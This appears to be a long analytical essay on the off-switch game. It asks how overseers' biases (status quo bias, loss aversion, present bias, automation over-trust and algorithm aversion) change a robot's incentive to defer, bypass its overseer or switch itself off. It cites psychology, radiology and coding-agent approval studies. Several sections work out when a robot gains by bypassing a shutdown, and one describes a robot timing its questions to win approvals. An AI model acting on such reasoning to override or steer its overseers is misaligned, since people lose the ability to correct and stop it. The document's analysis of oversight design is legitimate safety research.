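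A constant bonus for the default may be the wrong way to describe an overseer who is hardly paying attention. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's rule has the form one would expect if 17% of people kept the status quo without considering the alternatives and everyone else chose as they would in the neutral version. If the same holds for an off switch, then in 17% of cases the overseer would keep the default whatever U is.

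If the overseer of the earlier robot (G = 8, L = 4) has a neutral interface and errs on 30% of good actions and 30% of harmful ones, deferring to her is worth 4.4 and Δ is 0.4. If the robot instead runs unless stopped, the 17% of cases she doesn't consider have the same result as bypassing her, and Δ shrinks to 0.33. If the robot waits for approval, the action is blocked in those cases whether it is good or harmful, as with the lightning in the earlier example. Δ then falls to −0.35, so the robot bypasses her.

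The two descriptions differ in how often the overseer allows a disaster. An overseer who adds a constant bonus of 2.5 to the value of leaving the robot running will never allow an action worth −100, while one who ignores 17% of proposals will allow 17% of such actions. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that the bias weakened as people's preferences grew stronger, which supports the constant bonus. The results on decision time suggest that an overseer in a hurry behaves more like one who ignores a fixed share of proposals.

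Under either description, whoever designs the interface chooses which error the overseer will mostly make. If missed shutdowns would do far more harm than refusals, the designer should make the robot wait for approval and make that step hard to bypass. If harm is rare and mild, letting the robot run unless stopped wastes less of its work. The choice of default can also make up for an overseer's poor judgement. For the robot with μ = 1 and σ = 2, a default bonus of c = 2 offsets noise of τ = 4 if the robot runs unless stopped, just as a permissive threshold did earlier. If the robot waits for approval, the same bonus lowers Δ to −0.24.

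### Losses that count for more than gains

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often the current state. The usual formula for how a change x feels is

v(x) = x^α if x is zero or more, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α if x is below zero.

An α below 1 means each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. A λ above 1 represents loss aversion. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88 and λ at 2.25. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 607 estimates, Brown, Imai, Vieider and Camerer found an average λ slightly below 2.

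In the basic off-switch game, loss aversion alone causes no mistakes, because the overseer knows U and a loss multiplied by 2.25 is still a loss. If she is also noisy, loss aversion can make her more useful, because harmful actions stand out more. In the first invented case, the action is worth +10 or −10 and the overseer is Boltzmann-rational with β = 5. If she feels the loss as −22.5, she lets the harmful action through about 1% of the time instead of 12%, and Δ rises from 1.8 to 2.1.

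Mistakes appear when a single proposal contains both gains and losses. This can happen when the overseer doesn't know how the action will turn out, which the basic game rules out. Suppose an action has a 65% chance of gaining 10 and a 35% chance of losing 10. It is worth 6.5 − 3.5 = +3 on average. With λ = 2.25, and ignoring α, it feels to her like 6.5 − 7.9 = −1.4, so she presses the switch. When the stakes are even, she allows an action only if its chance of success exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is about 69%. With λ = 2 the threshold is 67%, so she still refuses. Including α would not change these thresholds, because it shrinks an equal gain and loss by the same factor. In prospect theory, people also give large probabilities too little weight, which would make her stricter still.

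The overseer can make the same mistake even when nothing is uncertain. In describing the standard explanation for status quo bias, Ritov and Baron note that a change usually makes some things better and others worse. An action might save the overseer time, a gain of 8, but reveal personal information, a loss of 5. Its net value is +3, but if she weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, it feels like −3.25.

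Loss aversion of this kind is a threshold shift that grows with the stakes. If success gains s and failure loses s, the overseer behaves as if

b = s(λ − 1)/(λ + 1).

With λ = 2.25, b is about 3.8 for stakes of 10 and about 38 for stakes of 100. A robot that measured her caution at stakes of 10 and assumed the same b at stakes of 100 would underestimate b by a factor of about ten.

Suppose the robot makes two kinds of proposal that the overseer can tell apart but the robot can't. Four out of five have a 65% chance of success and are worth +3 on average. The rest have a 20% chance and are worth −6 on average. Bypassing her brings the robot 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2 on average. An overseer without loss aversion stops only the bad proposals, so deferring to her is worth 2.4 and Δ is 1.2. A loss-averse overseer stops everything, so deferring is worth 0 and Δ is −1.2. The robot should bypass the loss-averse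 overseer if her extra weight on losses is a mistake, but not if it reflects what she really cares about.

### When shutdown is the loss

So far the overseer has treated "nothing happens" as her reference point. If the robot is halfway through a task, she may already think of the finished result as hers. In the same gamble with stakes of 10, success then feels like no change, shutdown feels like losing 10, and failure feels like losing 20. Since every change from her reference point is a loss, λ multiplies all of them and cancels out when she compares shutting the robot down with letting it continue.

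Only α still affects her choice. Losing 20 feels less than twice as bad as losing 10, so she will gamble to avoid the certain loss. With α = 0.88, she lets the robot continue whenever its chance of success is above about 46%. Her threshold shift was +3.8 at the start and is now about −0.9. She would refuse to let the robot begin a task with a 60% chance of success but would let it finish one with a 48% chance, even though finishing is worth −0.4 on average. Designers who rely on a human to stop tasks midway can therefore expect missed shutdowns from the same person who refuses too many tasks at the start.

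Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in. One of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments comes close to this. Students ran a regional airline and leased either a small or a large fleet for each of two years, with a new forecast each year and no cost for switching. Of the 23 students who began with a bad forecast, 43% leased the large fleet. Of the 28 who had a good forecast in the first year and a bad one in the second, 57% leased the large fleet in the bad year. Half of this group had chosen it in the good year and kept it.

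With groups this small, a difference of 14 points could easily be due to chance. A shifted reference point would produce a difference in this direction, but so would simple inertia. The students also had no investment in the first year's lease that they could hope to recover, so the experiment shows persistence more than escalation in the strict sense. An overseer who has spent a morning setting up a robot's task has more reason to persist than the students did.

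### The dispute over loss aversion

Researchers disagree about how general loss aversion is and whether it explains status quo bias. *Inertia and loss aversion* (2006) describes the usual explanation, which is that losing the current option seems worse than gaining the alternative seems good. Ritov and Baron found that inaction matters more than the current state. This counts against the explanation, because loss aversion should make people favour what they already have even when they must act to keep it. However, people might treat inaction as a reference point for judging gains and losses. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov found that people always judged acts more harshly than omissions when both led to the worse outcome, but the difference shrank or reversed when both led to the better outcome.

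Gal and Rucker went further in 2018, arguing that the evidence does not support loss aversion as a general principle and that whether losses outweigh gains depends on the context. In 2020, Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the choice problems from the 1979 paper in 19 countries and found mostly the same patterns. That is good evidence for prospect theory as a description of risky choice, but weaker evidence for λ, because most of those problems involve only gains or only losses and so don't test how people weigh one against the other. The meta-analytic average of nearly 2 is more direct evidence about λ, but an average can't rule out Gal and Rucker's claim that the effect varies with context.

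The dispute matters for off-switch design because the two explanations predict different behaviour when the default changes. An overseer who refuses good actions out of inertia should start missing shutdowns once the robot runs unless stopped, whereas one who refuses them because she weighs possible losses heavily should keep pressing the switch. A designer could test this by trying both interfaces with the same people and the same proposals.

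### A machine that corrects for loss aversion

Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, tested whether a machine that knows about a bias of this kind can compensate for it. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler facing several slot machines. In the assistive version, a robot sees which option the human chooses and may substitute another. It also sees what kind of reward follows, but doesn't know how much the human values it.

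The simulated human balanced trying new options against repeating good ones, but she perceived rewards and probabilities in the distorted way that prospect theory describes, with λ set to 2. The robot had the exact settings of her bias. After each round, it looked for reward values that would explain her past choices if she had perceived them with that distortion. It then removed the distortion and picked the option with the highest estimated value.

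The researchers ran 300 trials of 300 rounds each in two settings with two options. The table gives the average total reward.

| Who chooses | Risky option is better | Safe option is better |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased learner | 100.44 | 155.94 |
| Biased human alone | 81.98 | 161.41 |
| Biased human with robot | 84.12 | 159.18 |

When the risky option was better, the robot recovered only about 12% of the reward lost to the bias, and the improvement narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). When the safe option was better, the biased human got more reward than the unbiased learner, and the robot's corrections lowered her reward. Koller and colleagues nonetheless regard moving closer to the unbiased learner as desirable in both settings.

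The test favoured the robot, which knew both the form and the strength of the bias and faced a simulated person who followed the model exactly. The robot could also replace her choices. In an off-switch game, replacing a press of the off switch with permission to act amounts to bypassing the overseer, and a robot would need a much larger gain than this robot achieved to justify it.

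## Short-sighted overseers

Short-sightedness, or myopia, shifts an overseer's threshold by an amount that depends on when the costs and benefits arrive, whereas the shift from loss aversion grows with the stakes. Myopia can shift the threshold in either direction, so a short-sighted overseer stops some good actions whose costs come first and allows some harmful actions whose benefits come first.

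### Three forms of myopia

An overseer with a short planning horizon gives full weight to everything up to some point and ignores everything after it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers merging into traffic. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead and cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front. Those who planned seven steps ahead merged normally, however much they cared about speed.

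An overseer whose discount factor is too low reduces the value of a future gain by the same proportion for each period of delay. With a factor of 0.8, a gain counts for 80% of its value if it comes one period later and 64% if it comes two periods later. Some discounting may be reasonable, so she is short-sighted only if her factor is lower than her interests warrant.

Present bias is extra weight on the present compared with every later moment. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, and O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, used a simple formula for it:

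perceived value = u₀ + κ(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the value that arrives now, u₁ the value one period later, and so on. The ordinary discount factor is δ, and κ represents present bias, with κ = 1 meaning no bias and lower values meaning stronger bias. Economists call this quasi-hyperbolic discounting and usually write κ as β, but here β stands for noise. The examples below set δ to 1, so U is the value that comes now plus κ times the total value that comes later.

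The table shows how much a unit of value counts for each kind of overseer.

| Delay in periods | Horizon of two periods | Discount factor of 0.8 | Present bias of κ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

The present-biased overseer will still press the switch to prevent a harm ten periods away if the harm is large enough, while the overseer with the short horizon ignores any harm that far off.

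Present bias also makes people change their minds. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of an unpleasant job that takes seven hours on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. Asked in February, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours. On 1 April, most people are apt to put the job off. Under the formula, this happens whenever κ is below 7/8, because eight hours later then seem better than seven hours now. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that discounting by a constant factor is the only form of discounting that can never produce such a reversal.

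### How strong present bias is

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, had 100 people choose over seven weeks how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on a later date. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks for immediate work than for any later date, which gave an estimated κ of 0.83. The design suits this purpose because people experience the effort at a known time. They may not spend a payment until long after they receive it, so choices about money are a poor guide to how they weigh present and future experience.

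Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies and found the same difference between money and other things. Their estimate of κ is 0.938 for money after correction for selective reporting (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972), and 0.750 for non-monetary rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias for effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for consumable rewards such as food.

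The value κ = 0.3 in the examples that follow is therefore much more extreme than the average person's bias, which makes the errors easy to see. It could also represent an overseer whose discount factor is too low, as long as everything happens either now or one period later.

### The same bias in opposite directions

An overseer faces two proposals: an investment that gives her −2 now and +5 later, and a delayed harm that gives her +2 now and −5 later.

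| Proposal | U | Value as she perceives it | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | −2 + 5 = +3 | −2 + 0.3 × 5 = −0.5 | Presses the switch |
| Delayed harm | 2 − 5 = −3 | 2 − 0.3 × 5 = +0.5 | Allows it |

A short-sighted overseer is too cautious about investments and too permissive about delayed harms. She stops a good investment when the immediate loss is between 30% and 100% of the later gain, and she allows a harmful action when the immediate gain is between 30% and 100% of the later loss. A constant threshold shift cannot describe both errors. She would make no mistakes if all the consequences of an action came at the same moment.

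Once the immediate part of an action is fixed, however, a threshold does describe her. If the action costs c now, she allows it only when the later gain exceeds c/κ, so the action must be worth more than

b = c(1 − κ)/κ.

For an immediate gain, c and b are both negative. With κ = 0.3, b is about +4.7 for a cost of 2 and −4.7 for a gain of 2.

### What a robot that knows this should do

The published off-switch papers do not solve this case, but the formula for Δ applies directly. Suppose the robot knows κ and the immediate part of the action and is unsure only about the later part. As before, its uncertainty is σ = 2 and the overseer makes no random errors.

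| Immediate part | Robot's estimate of U (μ) | Δ | Robot's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 2 | +1 | −0.82 | Bypass |
| Costs 2 | −1 | 0.01 | Defer |
| Gains 2 | +1 | 0.01 | Defer |
| Gains 2 | −1 | −0.82 | Switch itself off |

With an unbiased overseer, Δ would be 0.40 in every row.

When a short-sighted overseer judges investments, her only error is to shut down the robot when it should continue, so a robot that expects to do good has a reason to bypass her. The robot learns very little from a shutdown, because she shuts it down unless the later gain is above 6.7. Her permission would be strong evidence in favour of the investment.

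When the gain comes first, the robot learns little about the delayed part from the overseer's permission, which rules out only later losses above 6.7. A robot that expects the action to do good is right to defer, but deferring gives it almost no protection. A robot that expects harm does better to switch itself off. Her permission would raise its estimate of U only from −1 to about −0.85, so it would still have no reason to act.

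Average accuracy may not reveal that an overseer is short-sighted. Suppose that 80 out of 100 proposals have all their consequences at one moment, and that 40 of these proposals are good and 40 are bad. She judges all 80 correctly. The other 20 are ten good investments that she wrongly stops and ten delayed harms that she wrongly allows. She is therefore wrong about 10 of the 50 good proposals and 10 of the 50 bad ones, so her error rates f and m are both 0.2, the same as those of the noisy overseer in the earlier comparison.

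Now the robot proposes an action that loses 2 immediately and has a 60% chance of gaining 5 later, otherwise nothing. Bypassing the overseer is worth 1. Using her average error rates, f = m = 0.2, the robot calculates that deferring is worth 1.28, so it defers. But she stops the action whether or not the gain is coming, so deferring is actually worth 0. If the action instead gains 2 immediately and has a 60% chance of losing 5 later, deferring seems to be worth 0.28 by the same averages. It is actually worth −1, because she allows the action whether or not the loss is coming. To decide whether to defer, the robot needs her error rates for actions whose gains and losses have the same timing.

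### Why a mild bias can still be costly

With κ = 0.75, the average for non-monetary rewards, the overseer would judge both original proposals correctly. For an action that costs 2 now, b would be only 0.67 and Δ would fall from 0.40 to about 0.35. A robot with μ = 1 and σ = 2 would have reason to bypass her only if the immediate cost exceeded about 6. Present bias of the strength that experimenters usually find therefore gives a robot little reason to bypass an overseer, at least when she must decide now or never.

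Present bias does more damage when the overseer can put the decision off. O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish sophisticated people, who foresee that they will still be present-biased later, from naive people, who expect that they won't be. They prove that when costs are immediate, even a very small bias can severely harm a naive person, while a sophisticated person loses little from a small bias.

Suppose the investment can start on any day, and each day of delay reduces the eventual gain by 0.5. With κ = 0.75, starting today seems worth −2 + 0.75 × 5 = 1.75 to the overseer, and starting tomorrow seems worth 0.75 × (4.5 − 2) = 1.875. She would accept the offer if it expired today, but because she can delay, she tells the robot to wait and expects to approve the plan tomorrow. The next day she makes the same comparison and tells the robot to wait again. After six days, the whole value of 3 is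 gone.

It is unclear how naive people are about their own present bias. Augenblick and Rabin estimated that their participants understood only 9–18% of it. Cerrone and colleagues (2026) found more awareness in a similar online experiment. Their participants chose to do 14% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, and had predicted they would choose 10% fewer.

### Asking in advance and asking on the day

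With κ = 0.3, the overseer's answer depends on when the robot asks. If it describes the investment a day ahead, both the cost and the gain are in the future, so she weighs them equally. The plan seems worth 0.3 × (−2 + 5) = +0.9, and she approves. When the cost arrives, the plan seems worth −0.5, and she presses the switch. The reverse happens with the delayed harm, which seems worth −0.9 in advance and +0.5 once the gain is immediate.

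Only an overseer with present bias approves the investment a day ahead and then rejects it on the day. An overseer with a constant discount factor of 0.3 rejects it both times. One with a horizon of two periods rejects it a day ahead, when she sees the cost but not the gain, and approves it on the day, when she sees both.

For the present-biased overseer, a designer has to decide which of her two answers the robot should follow.

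| Rule | Investment | Delayed harm |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier answer counts | Goes ahead (+3) | Stopped (0) |
| The later answer counts | Stopped (0) | Goes ahead (−3) |
| Any refusal counts | Stopped (0) | Stopped (0) |

The earlier answer looks best here partly because the example's U counts both periods equally, which assumes that her view from a distance is the right one. O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that comparing outcomes for such a person is "in principle problematic", because her preferences at different times conflict, but they regard the long-run view as the natural standard in most situations. One reason is that the overseer would approve the investment on every day except the one when she has to pay for it, and people generally seem to recognise this about themselves. Laibson's model predicts that they will want to restrict their own later choices, for instance by putting money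 into an asset that takes time to sell. O'Donoghue and Rabin point to savings clubs and alcohol clinics as evidence that some do.

An overseer could restrict herself in the same way by requiring a day's notice to cancel an approved plan. She would then always decide at least a day ahead, and would let the investment proceed. But a switch that takes a day to work is useless in an emergency, and if she also keeps an immediate switch, she can still use it to cancel the investment on the day.

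However, the overseer may have learned something new by the time she presses, and a robot that holds her to yesterday's approval ignores it. Suppose there is a probability q that she has learned that the investment's gain will never come, which makes the investment worth −2 instead of 3. She presses whether or not she has learned this. The expected value of ignoring the press is then 3(1 − q) − 2q, which is positive as long as q is below 60%. If the bad news would instead make the investment worth −20, q must be below about 13%.

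It is also not obvious that her earlier self has more authority than the self who bears the cost. The economist Bernheim defends a standard of welfare, developed with Rangel, that is based on people's choices and doesn't assume a hidden true objective behind them. Under that standard, an option is clearly better only if the person never chooses the alternative when both are available. Her two answers about the investment contradict each other, so the standard would not rank going ahead above stopping. The case of the overseer who keeps postponing would be clearer, because she prefers starting at once to losing the plan altogether, both in advance and on the day.

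For most robots, the rule that any refusal counts seems the most defensible. It gives up the investment, but it avoids the delayed harm and leaves the switch working. If a robot may overrule a press whenever it attributes the press to present bias, a wrong estimate of κ is enough for it to escape control. Exceptions make sense where the overseer asked in advance to be held to a plan and the worst outcome is mild.

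### Who decides when to ask

A robot that chooses when to ask the overseer can often determine her answer without lying to her or hiding anything. If it seeks approval, it can propose the investment a day ahead and the delayed harm at the last moment, and she will approve both. Together the two actions are worth 3 − 3 = 0. Asking about both in advance would have brought 3, because she would have approved only the investment.

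A robot like the one in *The Oversight Game* could pick up this habit in training. If it earned rewards for approvals, it could learn to ask when people are most likely to agree. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) identifies a related problem in systems that serve people whose preferences change, such as someone who asks an AI to disregard her earlier requests and help her order fast food. It finds that common training methods most closely resemble objectives that reward the system for influencing what people want or for keeping their preferences fixed.

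Asking early and treating the answer as final would lock in a preference, even when doing so happens to serve the overseer well. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that fitting a system to a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent her longer-term commitments. It adds that satisfying people's expressed preferences doesn't show whether the system respected their agency or shaped what they came to want. In the off-switch game, the simplest precaution is for people to set the schedule of questions themselves, so that the robot asks about every action of a given kind at the same time relative to that action's first consequences.

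### Reasonable doubt about the robot's forecasts

An overseer can discount the future heavily without being short-sighted. Suppose she thinks the robot's long-range forecasts come true only 30% of the time, and that nothing happens later when they don't. She values the investment at −2 + 0.3 × 5 = −0.5, so she presses the switch, and she values the delayed harm at +0.5, so she allows it. On the day, she makes the same decisions as the overseer with κ = 0.3.

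If she is right about the forecasts, the investment is worth −0.5 on average. A robot that mistakes her doubt for present bias will bypass her, expecting to gain 3, and lose 0.5 on average. A constant discount factor can also reflect real risk. If a promised gain has a 20% chance of falling through in each period, a factor of 0.8 is correct.

The overseer may also be wrong about long-range forecasts because she cannot check them. The robot may then do best not to ask her, as in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, but only if its own information is good. Long-range forecasts are hard to verify before the outcome is known, so the robot may have had little chance to discover that its own are poor. Its confidence in them is therefore weak evidence that the overseer is wrong.

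Asking her in advance helps separate the two explanations. Present bias makes her approve the investment when the decision is still ahead, while doubt about the forecast makes her refuse it on both days. The test can fail if she learns something between the two questions, because a rational overseer may then also change her mind.

The robot can sometimes avoid the question by changing the plan. If 1 of the investment's 5 units of gain can arrive immediately, the present-biased overseer values the plan at −2 + 1 + 0.3 × 4 = +0.2 and allows it. The doubtful overseer does the same, since she can see the first unit for herself. For the delayed harm, moving 1 of the 5 units of loss to the present lowers the plan's apparent value to −0.2, and both overseers press the switch.

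## Overseers who trust the machine too much or too little

An overseer who doubts the robot's long-range forecasts still weighs each proposal, but some overseers accept or refuse a proposal just because a machine made it, so their answer doesn't depend on U. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) describes human oversight as a rule that takes in the case, the machine's output and the human's own expertise and returns "accept" or "reject". When an overseer trusts the machine too much or too little, the case and her expertise no longer affect the result.

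### Approval without checking

From here on, c stands for the share of decisions in which the overseer accepts the proposal unchecked, whatever it is worth. In the remaining share, 1 − c, she decides as she otherwise would. Applying the published payoffs to her gives the robot's best response. An unchecked approval has the same result as never asking her. If the robot expects its action to do good, its best alternative to deferring is to bypass her, so

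Δ with over-trust = (1 − c) × Δ without it.

With G = 8, L = 4 and perfect judgement whenever she looks, Δ is 4 if she checks everything and 0.4 if c is 0.9. Because Δ is still positive, the robot proposes its action and leaves the switch alone, as its designers wanted, but 3.6 of the 4 units of expected harm still occur. Testing whether the robot respects the switch would not reveal how little harm the switch prevents. The incentive is also fragile, because the robot would bypass her if asking lowered the expected payoff by more than 0.4.

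For an overseer with otherwise perfect judgement, c is simply the miss rate m, so a robot with G = 4 and L = 8 still switches itself off rather than ask once c passes 0.5. In general the limit on c is G/L, so a robot that expects ten times as much harm as good will ask only if the overseer checks at least 90% of its proposals. The robot's own pessimism protects people here, but an inattentive overseer is dangerous when the robot wrongly expects to do good.

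These formulas assume that the overseer is equally likely to skip the check whether the action is good or harmful. If she judges perfectly when she checks, only the share of harmful proposals she leaves unchecked matters, because approving a good action without checking it does no harm. An overseer who approves 95% of proposals without checking them is as useful as a perfect one if every harmful proposal is among the 5% she checks. But if harmful proposals look routine, she can check half of all proposals and still catch none of the harmful ones.

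### Refusal without checking

Let d be the share of decisions in which the overseer presses the switch regardless of the proposal. This multiplies the value of deferring by 1 − d. If she otherwise judges perfectly, d is her rate of false shutdowns, and the results for an over-cautious overseer also apply here. With G = 8 and L = 4, the robot bypasses her once d exceeds 0.5. A robot that expects harm never has a reason to bypass her.

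| Overseer | Δ when the robot expects good (G = 8, L = 4) | Δ when it expects harm (G = 4, L = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Checks everything | 4 | 4 |
| Accepts half unchecked (c = 0.5) | 2 | 0 |
| Accepts 90% unchecked (c = 0.9) | 0.4 | −3.2 (switches itself off) |
| Refuses half unchecked (d = 0.5) | 0 | 2 |
| Refuses 90% unchecked (d = 0.9) | −3.2 (bypasses her) | 0.4 |

A hopeful robot accepts distrust only up to L/G, and this limit falls as the robot gets better at its job. For example, a robot with G = 9.5 and L = 1 bypasses an otherwise perfect overseer once she refuses more than about 11% of proposals without looking at them.

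One person can have both faults, approving most proposals without checking them and occasionally refusing one out of irritation. With G = 8 and L = 4, Δ is then 4 − 4c − 8d. At c = 0.9, her over-trust leaves the robot so little to gain from deferring to her that groundless refusals in just over 5% of decisions are enough to make it bypass her.

Psychologists call this kind of distrust algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants made forecasts, such as how well MBA applicants would do as students, then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including some errors, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Participants also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same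 mistake.

That distrust is out of proportion to the record, but people don't always react this way. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. Their participants generally had not watched the algorithm fail. The two results are consistent if people start out trusting a machine and overreact to its first visible mistake. If so, the same overseer could move from a high c to a high d within a day.

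### Evidence that people fail to check

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the older experiments, many of them on aviation and process control. It distinguishes complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system, from automation bias, which is undue reliance on a machine's advice. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't remove it. Automation bias leads people to overlook problems the machine failed to report and to follow wrong advice. It also affects both experts and beginners, and the review concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

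Both of those errors are missed shutdowns if the machine the overseer trusts is the robot itself. They can be false shutdowns if she relies on a separate warning system that wrongly flags the robot as dangerous. Over-trust can therefore lead to missed or false shutdowns, depending on which machine's advice she follows.

The best-known demonstration with a physical robot is the fire experiment that Robinette, Li and colleagues reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* in 2016. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" as it led 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to a conference room. For some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and circled twice, and for several it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. Artificial smoke then filled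 the corridor and an alarm went off. The robot, now brightly lit, pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway the volunteers had entered through.

All 26 people in the main part of the experiment followed the robot, including the half it had just guided badly. Another 16 people took part in smaller trials in which the robot had more serious faults. Robinette told R&D World that only three of the 42 people across all the trials left through the marked exit. People questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

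Following the robot to the back exit was not clearly a mistake, since a building's own guide robot might know a better way out. Following its directions to the dark room is harder to excuse. Some volunteers may also have suspected that the fire was staged and trusted the university more than the robot. According to Georgia Tech, people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. If the pressure of an emergency explains the difference, a shutdown drill in a calm office will underestimate c.

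Radiology studies give better numbers because researchers know the right answer to each case. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, every experience group rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for inexperienced readers, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for very experienced ones. The study had no comparison without AI, so these numbers don't show how much of the gap comes from wrong advice lowering accuracy and how much from correct advice raising it.

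We can roughly estimate c from a later study. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median share of cancers readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was nothing to find. If the readers would otherwise have found 71% of those same cancers, they behaved like an overseer with c = 0.45. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Someone deliberately weighing the AI's opinion against her own would have no obvious reason to look less, so the eye movements favour unchecked approval as the explanation.

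Familiarity with AI does not solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. The physicians diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model, and for one group the researchers planted errors in the advice on half of the cases. That group scored about 73%, against 85% for the other group. The drop is smaller than in the mammography studies, partly because half of the misled group's advice was still correct.

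### What an approval rate can and cannot show

Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, now ask users for an enormous number of approvals. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Anthropic suggests that many of these users are clicking by reflex, which may well be true, but the 97% approval rate cannot establish it.

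Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. An overseer who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97% of requests and has m = 0. An overseer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but she lets through about 29 of the 30 harmful ones, so she has m = 0.97. Because their approval rates are the same, somebody has to know which requests were harmful to tell the two overseers apart.

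Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything. But a user may reject a plan because she wants a different design, so this rate doesn't measure how well she would spot a dangerous plan.

Anthropic tested how often people refuse a harmful request in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers worked on a coding task in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

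Assuming that testers who checked a dangerous command always recognised the danger, 83% of dangerous commands went unchecked early in the session and 95% later. For a robot with G = 8 and L = 4, Δ would fall from 0.68 to 0.2. A robot that expected harm, with G = 4 and L = 8, would have switched itself off in both periods. Some testers must have read the command without understanding it, which counts as unchecked in c. Failing to read a command and failing to understand it have the same effect on the robot's choice, but they need different remedies.

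The testers were probably more careless than they would be at work, because they had no project of their own to lose and were in an environment built for the study. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change, an automatic check that takes over most approvals. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation causes fatigue, and asks for more independent evidence on a separate claim about resistance to malicious instructions. The 13.6% is the best available figure for this kind of oversight, but nobody outside Anthropic seems to have repeated the experiment.

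Combining the two sets of figures shows how little a robot might gain by asking. If m is 0.864, as it was for the testers, and f is 0.03, which treats every refusal by ordinary users as a mistake, the upper limit on G/L for deferring is (1 − m)/f, or about 4.5. After 50 requests the limit is below 2. An agent whose commands are nearly always useful could have a G/L far above either figure, so in the game it would do better to stop asking. This overstates the case for bypassing, since some of the refusals were surely justified and a refused command usually leads to another attempt rather than the loss of the whole task. Still, a few unjustified refusals can outweigh the benefit of a check that catches about one danger in seven.

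According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point either turned on a mode that skips permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. In the game's terms, these users have chosen c = 1 for the actions the agent no longer asks about. This is not over-trust if the agent can't reach anything of value.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) finds that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and in over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

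The reasons for interrupting make that interpretation less reassuring. In about a third of cases the user wanted to supply missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. These interruptions show that the user was checking whether the work was useful, but not that she would have noticed a harmful command in time. Long-standing users may also differ from those who gave up after a few sessions, so the figures may not describe how any one person changes.

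### Why the share of unchecked approvals grows

An overseer can sensibly approve some proposals without checking them, because checking takes effort. Suppose a check lowers the overseer's utility by 0.5 and a harmful action would lower it by 20. She knows nothing about the robot except its record, and uses Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of harm at 1/(n + 2) after n harmless proposals in a row. Checking is worthwhile as long as 20/(n + 2) exceeds 0.5, so she should stop after 38 harmless proposals. If a harmful action would lower her utility by 2,000, she should keep checking for almost 4,000 proposals.

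By this standard, an overseer trusts the robot too much when she checks it less than its record and the stakes justify. After fifty safe requests, she can reasonably stop reading commands that could delete a scratch file, but not commands that could delete a company's database. A robot can build its record on small matters and then propose something large, and if she treats both the same way, she will check too little when L is greatest.

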